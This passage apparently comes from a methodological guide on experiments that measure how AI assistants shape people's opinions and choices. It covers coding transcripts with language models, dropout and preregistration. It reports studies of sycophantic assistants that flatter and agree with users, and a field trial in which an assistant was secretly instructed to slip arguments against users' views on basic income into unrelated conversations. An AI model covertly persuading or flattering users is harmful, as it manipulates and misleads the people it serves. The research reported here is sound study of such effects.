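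Results from one model or prompt may not generalise to others. In the study of 30 decisions, the more agreeable assistant made no significant difference to divergence on average across two models. With GPT-4o, people's choices still converged by 0.09 SD, while with GPT-5.2 they moved 0.03 SD apart, which was not significantly different from zero. The difference between the models was significant. A study that used only GPT-4o would have found that even a deliberately agreeable assistant brings people's choices closer together. Researchers who want to generalise should randomise across several models and wordings of the instructions, or limit their claim to the version they tested.

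### Coding what the assistant wrote

Researchers need to code transcripts to find out what an assistant did. Conlon and Schwardmann wrote a codebook of 201 considerations, such as "the task is boring" as a reason to do less work. They then gave 10,019 conversations to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which marked the considerations the assistant had raised and could add any missing from the codebook.

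Four research assistants coded 160 of the same conversations. They agreed with one another on 72.9% of the considerations and with the model on 79.0%. These figures overstate reliability, because most considerations are absent from any one conversation and two careless raters would often both answer "no". Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.37 between the humans and 0.5 between the humans and the model. The model was apparently at least as good as a typical research assistant, but the task was hard for both.

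#### Errors that differ between groups

Good overall agreement doesn't rule out a biased result, according to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026). Suppose two assistants each raise four supporting and four opposing arguments. The rater misses 30% of the first assistant's opposing arguments because they are worded gently, but only 10% of the second's, which are blunter. The rater identifies 90% of all the arguments correctly, yet the coded share of supporting arguments is 59% for the first assistant and 53% for the second, when the true share is 50% for both.

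Researchers should therefore check whether human ratings show the same difference between groups as the model's ratings do. In the 160 conversations, the humans rated the more agreeable assistant 0.69 points higher for flattery on a nine-point scale, and the model rated it 0.63 points higher. For agreement with the user, the difference was 1.16 points in the human ratings and 0.68 in the model's. Both sets of ratings showed the contrast, and the model's may have understated it.

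In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often models' coding errors lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models repeat 37 coding tasks from published studies, then used the results to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the most capable models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, more often by missing a real effect than by producing a false one. The risk was highest for results near the significance threshold. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but a result with a p-value of 0.04 that rests entirely on a model's codes still deserves suspicion.

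When a model codes the transcripts, researchers can correct its average by having humans code a random sample of them. Suppose the model codes 61% of considerations as supporting the user across 1,000 conversations. In a random 100 of those conversations, the model's figure is 60% and the humans' is 56%. The model's figure is 4 points higher than the humans' in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 is 61 − 4 = 57%. Researchers should make this correction separately for each group, since the model's errors may differ between groups.

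*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends that experts code 5–10% of the texts for this correction. This human-coded sample is small, and its error carries over into the corrected estimates. Baumann and colleagues found that such methods reduced false positives but made researchers miss more real effects.

A change of rater can also be mistaken for a change in the assistants. Conlon and Schwardmann used Claude Sonnet 4 to rate replies in their comparison of 102 assistants, but it was no longer available when they added newer models, so they rated those models' replies with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Sonnet 4.5 detects more opposing arguments than Sonnet 4, the switch could hide a rise in sycophancy over time. Rating the same replies with both would show how much the switch affects the results.

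#### Whole conversations and first replies

Later replies depend partly on what the user wrote, so Conlon and Schwardmann also coded the assistant's first replies to 60 fixed messages, one for each leaning in each task. The table shows how much more likely the assistant was to raise an argument if it matched the user's leaning.

| | Whole conversations | First replies to fixed messages |
|---|---|---|
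| Ordinary assistant | 29 points | 23 points |
| More agreeable assistant | 59 points | 66 points |

A study should report results for both first replies and whole conversations. First replies are better for comparing models because every model answers the same messages. Whole conversations show what people read, including whether the assistant backed down when they objected.

### People who choose to consult the assistant

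People who consult an assistant differ from people who work alone, and they may also bring it harder questions. Suppose people working alone answer 80% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones correctly, and an assistant raises both figures by 10 percentage points. If there are equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and people use the assistant on 20% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones, they will answer 58% of questions correctly with it and 72% without it. Comparing those two figures would make the assistant appear to lower accuracy by 14 points, even though it raises accuracy by 10 points on both kinds of question.

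Conlon and Schwardmann avoided this problem by measuring demand before they assigned anyone to a condition. For each task, participants said whether they would rather discuss that task or a later one with an AI, and the researchers honoured the choice for a random 1% of people. Random assignment then provided a control group both for people who wanted to chat and for people who didn't. With the ordinary assistant, choices converged by 0.20 SD in both groups. People were keener to chat about complex tasks and tasks with a right answer.

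When researchers can randomise only the opportunity for exposure, they can estimate the effect of exposure by dividing the effect of assignment by the increase in exposure, as in the puzzle experiment. Velez and colleagues report that assignment to the covert assistant raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If assignment affected only the people who received an argument because of it, the effect on them was about 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD.

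### When more people drop out of one group

Lee bounds, which BIT used in the births study, show how much unequal dropout could change an estimated effect. Suppose researchers assign ten people to a control group and ten to a chat group. All ten controls finish, scoring 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, an average of 55. Only eight of the chat group finish, with an average of 60, so the chat appears to raise scores by 5 points.

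To match the chat group's 80% completion rate, the researcher removes two people from the control group. Removing the two highest scorers leaves a control average of 45, so the estimated effect of the chat is +15. Removing the two lowest scorers instead leaves an average of 65, so the estimate is −5. As long as the chat made nobody more likely to finish, the effect on people who would finish whichever group they were in lies between −5 and +15.

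The bounds are narrower when dropout is more equal. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), 145 of 169 people finished in one group and 155 of 169 in the comparison group. Removing ten people from either end of the larger group could not reverse the result. Dropout was less equal in *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), where the researchers had to remove 29% of the control group for one task. The bounds on an apparent gain of 0.77 points then ran from a loss of 1.58 to a gain of 1.90.

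*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) used two methods to account for dropout. In the first experiment, 32 people dropped out of conversations in which a model argued against a conspiracy theory. Only three left the placebo chat, which had half as many participants, and nobody left a group that read a list of facts. The researchers first gave everyone who dropped out a final rating equal to their initial one. This assumes the conversation had no effect on them, which is too generous to the model if some left because it had annoyed them and hardened their views. The researchers also calculated Lee bounds, which showed that the model's effect on belief in people's own theory remained clear compared with the placebo but was less certain compared with the list of facts.

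Some dropout has a technical cause. In *Just the Facts* (2026), eight of the 26 people who left the second study had received no message from the AI because the software connection failed. Researchers should log such failures for each group, since they can happen only to people assigned to chat.

Researchers can create the same problem by excluding people after assignment. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) recruited 266 people for three groups, then excluded those whose messages or written reflections averaged under 40 characters. An engaging chatbot may elicit longer messages, so this rule could remove different kinds of people from each group. The paper reports a final sample of 259, but its group sizes add up to 249. With about 83 people per group and no adjustment for baseline measures, a comparison of two groups has 80% power only for effects of at least 0.43 SD.

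### How much the choices can matter

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* shows how much a result can depend on the researcher's choices. Its simulation covered 2,430 versions of one anchoring experiment, combining nine models, three sets of instructions, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. The anchoring index ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could have picked three models that showed strong anchoring and presented them as evidence that the effect was robust.

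The simulation used models as subjects, so it doesn't show how much results would vary with people. Some of the variation may reflect real differences between models and questions. Most of the choices concerned the experiment rather than the analysis, so researchers working with human participants would have to recruit new people for each version. That makes it much harder to try thousands of versions and report only one.

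Researchers still have many choices in how they analyse human data. Four reasonable analysis rules, applied to data from the same five people, gave average weights of advice from 0.26 to 0.81. Using a model to code transcripts adds more options, because trying another prompt takes little effort. Baumann and colleagues found that a researcher could get a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses with no true effect by choosing among the models and prompts they tested.

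Preregistration, a public and dated plan for the study, makes such searching easier to spot. A preregistered study can still depart from its plan. Velez and colleagues list six departures from theirs. For example, they compared weekly results with a larger control group than planned, but also reported the planned comparison. They also disclose that they ran one check after seeing preliminary results, and that they cancelled a later follow-up because the first effect was so small.

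### A checklist

Before collecting data, researchers should write down:

- the main outcome, the comparison and the smallest effect worth detecting, with the sample size it requires
- the exact model versions and full instructions, and which others they tried in pilots
- what they will do if the model refuses, fails or changes during the study
- the rules for outliers and exclusions, using only information from before random assignment where possible
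- how they will handle dropout, and whether they will cluster by person, issue or conversation
- the codebook, the rating model and its prompt, and how many transcripts humans will code
- which analyses test a prediction and which are exploratory

Readers of a published study can ask:

- Did the comparison group have no chat, a placebo conversation or a different assistant?
- Did the researchers analyse everyone they assigned, and how many people left each group?
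- Was the sample large enough for the effect they claim, especially if they claim that one effect is larger than another?
- Does the result cover several models, prompts and issues, or only one of each?
- Do human raters see the same difference between the groups' transcripts as the model does?
- Does the main result survive other reasonable rules for outliers and exclusions?
- Did the researchers register the plan before they saw the outcomes, and do they explain every change?

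## Testing whether laboratory effects appear in ordinary use

Researchers can measure precisely how far a conversation moves people's opinions and still not know how much assistants change opinions in everyday life. Suppose that in an experiment, a conversation about a new tax moves opinions by 10 points on average, but only 5% of an assistant's users ever have such a conversation. If those users respond as the participants did, the assistant moves average opinion among all its users by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points.

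The 10 points are the effect of a conversation that takes place, while the half point is the effect of having the assistant available, which also depends on what people choose to talk about and how closely they read the replies. Someone who wants help with a household budget, for example, may skim past a sentence about tax policy. Most persuasion experiments remove this variation by choosing the topic and paying people to discuss it.

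### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant

Velez and colleagues measured both effects in one experiment in the summer of 2026. They recruited registered voters in three US states and built an assistant with the usual features of commercial products, such as web search and voice. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 by default, but users could switch to Claude Sonnet 5. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to it by doing paid tasks, such as planning a trip. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks.

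| Group | People | Assistant during the eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | Argued against their view of universal basic income when it could | Unrelated topic |
| Overt | 632 | Ordinary | Argued openly against their view |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | Unrelated topic |

When a conversation already touched on subjects such as jobs, money or taxes, the covertly instructed assistant was supposed to mention basic income and add one or two sentences against the user's position. It was to do this at most once per conversation, and only if a natural opening arose. All participants could talk about whatever they liked, and they earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

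The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the home screen for all three groups, and exposure rose to 60% by the end. Without these changes, reaching 60% would have taken an estimated 11 more weeks. Only 44% of the covert group received at least one argument for the side the assistant was supposed to take.

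In the earlier sample-size example, the covert arguments' effect of 0.034 SD corresponds to a shift of about 1 percentage point in support for a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month. The single overt conversation's effect of 0.36 SD corresponds to a shift of about 21 points.

### Why the covert arguments did so little

Low exposure explains only part of the difference. Assignment led an extra 51% of people to receive an argument. If the arguments had moved those people as much as the overt conversation did (0.36 SD), the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18 SD, about five times the actual figure. So low exposure roughly halved the effect, and the rest of the gap arose because the arguments moved the people who received them much less than the overt conversation did.

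One likely reason is that the covert conversations contained less text about basic income. The sentences that named it totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. People had also started the covert conversations for some other purpose.

The delay before the survey probably matters too. The researchers measured the overt effect immediately after the chat, whereas someone in the covert group might have read their only argument weeks before the survey. Among people who had a conversation with an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect of assignment was 0.099 SD, three times the overall figure. These people weren't a random subset, so the comparison is only suggestive.

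A pilot during the familiarisation period supports the same conclusion. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that either covertly defended it or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, but the difference shrank to 0.10 SD after three weeks and 0.03 SD after about nine weeks. A covert instruction can evidently shift attitudes temporarily when people discuss the topic at length.

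The covert assistant was no more effective among participants who were predicted to give it more openings for persuasion. The researchers made these predictions by replaying participants' earlier conversations. The top third went on to receive 1.9 persuasive conversations each, and the bottom third received 0.8. This is a fairly weak test of whether more exposure produces a larger effect, because the groups differed by only about one brief mention per person.

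### How far the result extends

The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect runs from just below zero to 0.069 SD. The one-sided p-value was 0.025, so a two-sided test would have given about 0.05, the usual threshold. The effect was not significant in any of the seven weekly surveys. The evidence that covert persuasion had any effect is therefore marginal. Even the top of the interval is only a fifth of the overt effect, which is strong evidence that any covert effect was small.

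The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in conversations about work and money. Those subjects made up 4.5% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. A covert assistant would have had far fewer chances to bring up immigration or abortion, and users would have held firmer opinions on them.

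Payment probably increased exposure as well, since people had to hold ten conversations a week to earn it. But the effect may have been reduced because participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, and because they had used the assistant for only a month beforehand. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a trial of personalised chatbots, people in every group felt closer to the chatbot and thought it more competent as the sessions went on, so an assistant that someone has used for years might have more influence.

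A company could also give its assistant a bolder instruction, but users would be more likely to notice. Even with the restrained instruction, the covert group was 0.13 SD more inclined than the controls to think the assistant was trying to persuade them, and 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. They didn't send significantly fewer messages during the experiment.

#### When users raise the topic themselves

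A user who asks an assistant how to vote gives it an opportunity to persuade them, and the reply may be as long as an overt persuasive chat. But such requests are rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures in which requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. Elections and voting accounted for 0.51%, and politics, policy and social issues in general for 5.75%.

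A small share of conversations can still reach a large share of people. The covert assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, but over eight weeks those mentions reached 60% of the group. To estimate how many people an assistant could influence, researchers need to count the users reached over a period, as well as the conversations.

#### Repeated agreement

The result is a poor guide to how much assistants reinforce users' existing beliefs. A covert persuader can act only when its topic comes up, but a sycophantic assistant can agree with whatever the user brings up, so exposure limits reinforcement much less.

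*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated agreement more directly. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with an agreeable, neutral or challenging assistant, or had no assistant. After these conversations, people with the agreeable assistant were no more certain of their views than those with the neutral one, but more certain than those with the challenging one. Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks.

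This is some evidence against reinforcement building up with use. But participants chose from 16 topics, and someone who keeps returning to the same quarrel might respond differently.

The agreeable assistant affected how people regarded their friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between people's inclination to seek advice from those close to them and from the assistant was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. People who used the agreeable assistant were also less satisfied with their social interactions, at 5.51 compared with 5.70. If people eventually consult friends less, they will lose a source of disagreement, which could indirectly harden their views. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant change in how much time people spent with others, so this hadn't happened within three weeks.

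### Do people act on personal advice?

Velez and colleagues measured opinions, but many people want an assistant to help them decide what to do. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 people in the UK. Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a personal health, career or relationship matter, while a control group discussed hobbies with it instead. About 95% of participants completed a follow-up survey two to three weeks later.

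In that survey, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal matter reported following the assistant's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, whose assistant had also made suggestions. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice.

The 75.6% figure doesn't measure how much the assistant changed people's behaviour. Someone who already meant to see a doctor and was told to do so would count as following advice. The 16-point difference from the control group doesn't isolate the assistant's influence either, because advice about a health problem and advice about a hobby call for different actions. People may also have exaggerated, since the trial relied on their own reports.

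The trial's clearest causal result is that personalisation raised reported advice-following from 73.6% to 77.7%. The researchers tested this by randomly giving some versions of the assistant the participant's background details and survey answers. To measure the influence of the advice itself, researchers could find two reasonable actions for each problem, have the assistant recommend one at random, and later ask which one the person took.

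Following the advice didn't make people noticeably better off. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal matter had slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being than those who didn't, but the same was true in the control group, so people who act on suggestions may have been doing better anyway. Everyone talked to the assistant, so the trial can't show whether that was better than not talking to it.

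These results come from a single session with a filter that blocked harmful replies. Luettgau and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1% of participants would have seen a harmful reply without the filter.

### Better ratings, similar donations

Observing a choice with real money is more reliable than asking people whether they followed advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, 572 people took part as decision-makers or human advisers. The decision-makers consulted GPT-5.5, another participant or nobody, then chose how to divide a £97 prize they might win in a lottery between themselves and a malaria charity.

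People rated the model's advice about 0.9 standard deviations higher than human advice for quality and for how convincing it was. Donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was significant.

This is weaker evidence of no effect than it may seem. The test results imply that, compared with no advice, the model could have changed donations by anything from a £10 fall to a £1 rise. A Bayesian analysis favoured "no difference" between these two groups by a factor of only 2.4. The evidence that the model and the human advisers had similar effects is somewhat stronger, with a factor of 5.2. (Only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed it, but leaving out the others didn't change the result for donations.)

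Similar donations make sense because the model and the human advisers recommended similar amounts. When they suggested an amount, the model's average was £36.70 and the humans' was £35.90. The model also affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. People may have liked the model's advice partly because following it required little change to their plans.

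Conversations did change behaviour in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but the models had been instructed to persuade. The model in the donation experiment had no such instruction, so that experiment's results may be closer to what happens when someone consults an ordinary assistant. However, its participants had also been told to have the conversation.

### What conversation logs can and can't show

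Logs of real conversations avoid this problem because users chose the topics themselves. According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), field studies capture more natural behaviour than randomised trials but are worse at isolating causes.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used logs to study how people respond to an assistant's answers. They paired 489,283 answers with the user's next message and had a language model classify those messages. If an assistant writes that a museum closes at five, for example, "Where does it say that?" counts as checking and "Their website says six" as challenging. "Which bus goes there?" counts as accepting, because the user carries on without questioning the answer.

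When an answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation and the user engaged with it, the user checked or challenged it 28.7% of the time. The assistants appealed to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of these answers, but only 1.3% included a written web address. Users therefore often saw an appeal to authority with no source to open, though the released logs don't preserve every source shown on screen.

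Users did not necessarily believe the other 71.3% of answers. The logs don't record clicks on sources or searches elsewhere, so a user who looked up the closing time before asking about the bus would still count as accepting the answer. Users who closed the window don't appear at all, whether they were satisfied or had given up. A challenge doesn't prove good judgement either, because the user may be wrong.

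The classifications also contain errors. A human reviewer agreed with the model's label for 89% of the messages it had labelled as checking and 92% of those it had labelled as challenging. But Biswas and Lin didn't estimate how many checks and challenges the model had missed, so the true rate could be higher.

Political opinions are even harder to infer from logs. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.30 million conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9%. Most users in those political conversations wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and few stated an opinion.

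After the Associated Press called the 2024 US presidential election for Donald Trump, political conversations in the US more often contained opinions, and the views users expressed were more extreme. There was no comparable change elsewhere. The election result may have hardened people's views, led people with strong views to express them more often, or brought different people to the assistant. Researchers can't tell from the logs which of these happened, and Zu warns against treating prompts as ready-made data on attitudes. The conversations also don't come from a random sample of users, and one of the collections contains only chats that people chose to share publicly.

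Researchers can get round many of these limits by combining logs with surveys and random assignment, as Velez and colleagues did.

### Do chatbots moderate political views?

In spring 2026, the journalist John Burn-Murdoch argued in a Financial Times analysis that chatbots nudge people from extreme positions towards moderate ones. James Rosen-Birch criticised the analysis's design in UnHerd (2026). By his account, language models played the users, half of them with political opinions based on survey data, and discussed politics with leading chatbots. Burn-Murdoch then calculated each simulated user's final opinion as a weighted average of the initial opinion (80%) and the chatbot's reply (20%).

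If that description is right, the analysis did not measure any human beliefs, and the averaging made moderation almost inevitable. Suppose two users stand at 10 and 90 on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot gives both a reply at 50. Their final opinions are 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18 and 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82, so the gap between them shrinks from 80 points to 64. Even a sycophantic chatbot that replied at 30 to the first user and 70 to the second would appear to shrink the gap to 72. The gap could widen only if the replies were further apart than the users' own opinions.

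The 20% weight needs evidence from people using ordinary assistants. According to UnHerd, Burn-Murdoch justified it with a large study of models that researchers had told to persuade. That study can't show how much weight people give to an assistant that hasn't been told to persuade them.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's 30 decisions, a sycophantic assistant brought people with opposite leanings closer together, so Rosen-Birch's further claim that sycophancy makes convergence implausible doesn't follow. The simulation is not evidence that chatbots moderate political views, though they may well moderate some.

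Simulated users are better suited to testing what chatbots write. *AI Pandering* (2026), for example, describes an audit in which language models pose as users with different politics to test whether ChatGPT and Grok give them different information. An audit like this can measure how much the replies differ, but not how much they change people's beliefs or judgements.

Researchers could test the claim about moderation directly by recruiting people who rarely use assistants and offering a random half of them a free subscription. After several months, they would survey everyone's political views privately and compare the two halves, including the people who never used the subscription. Logs from consenting users would show how often politics came up. If the effect were as small as that of the covert arguments, the study would need thousands of people in each half.
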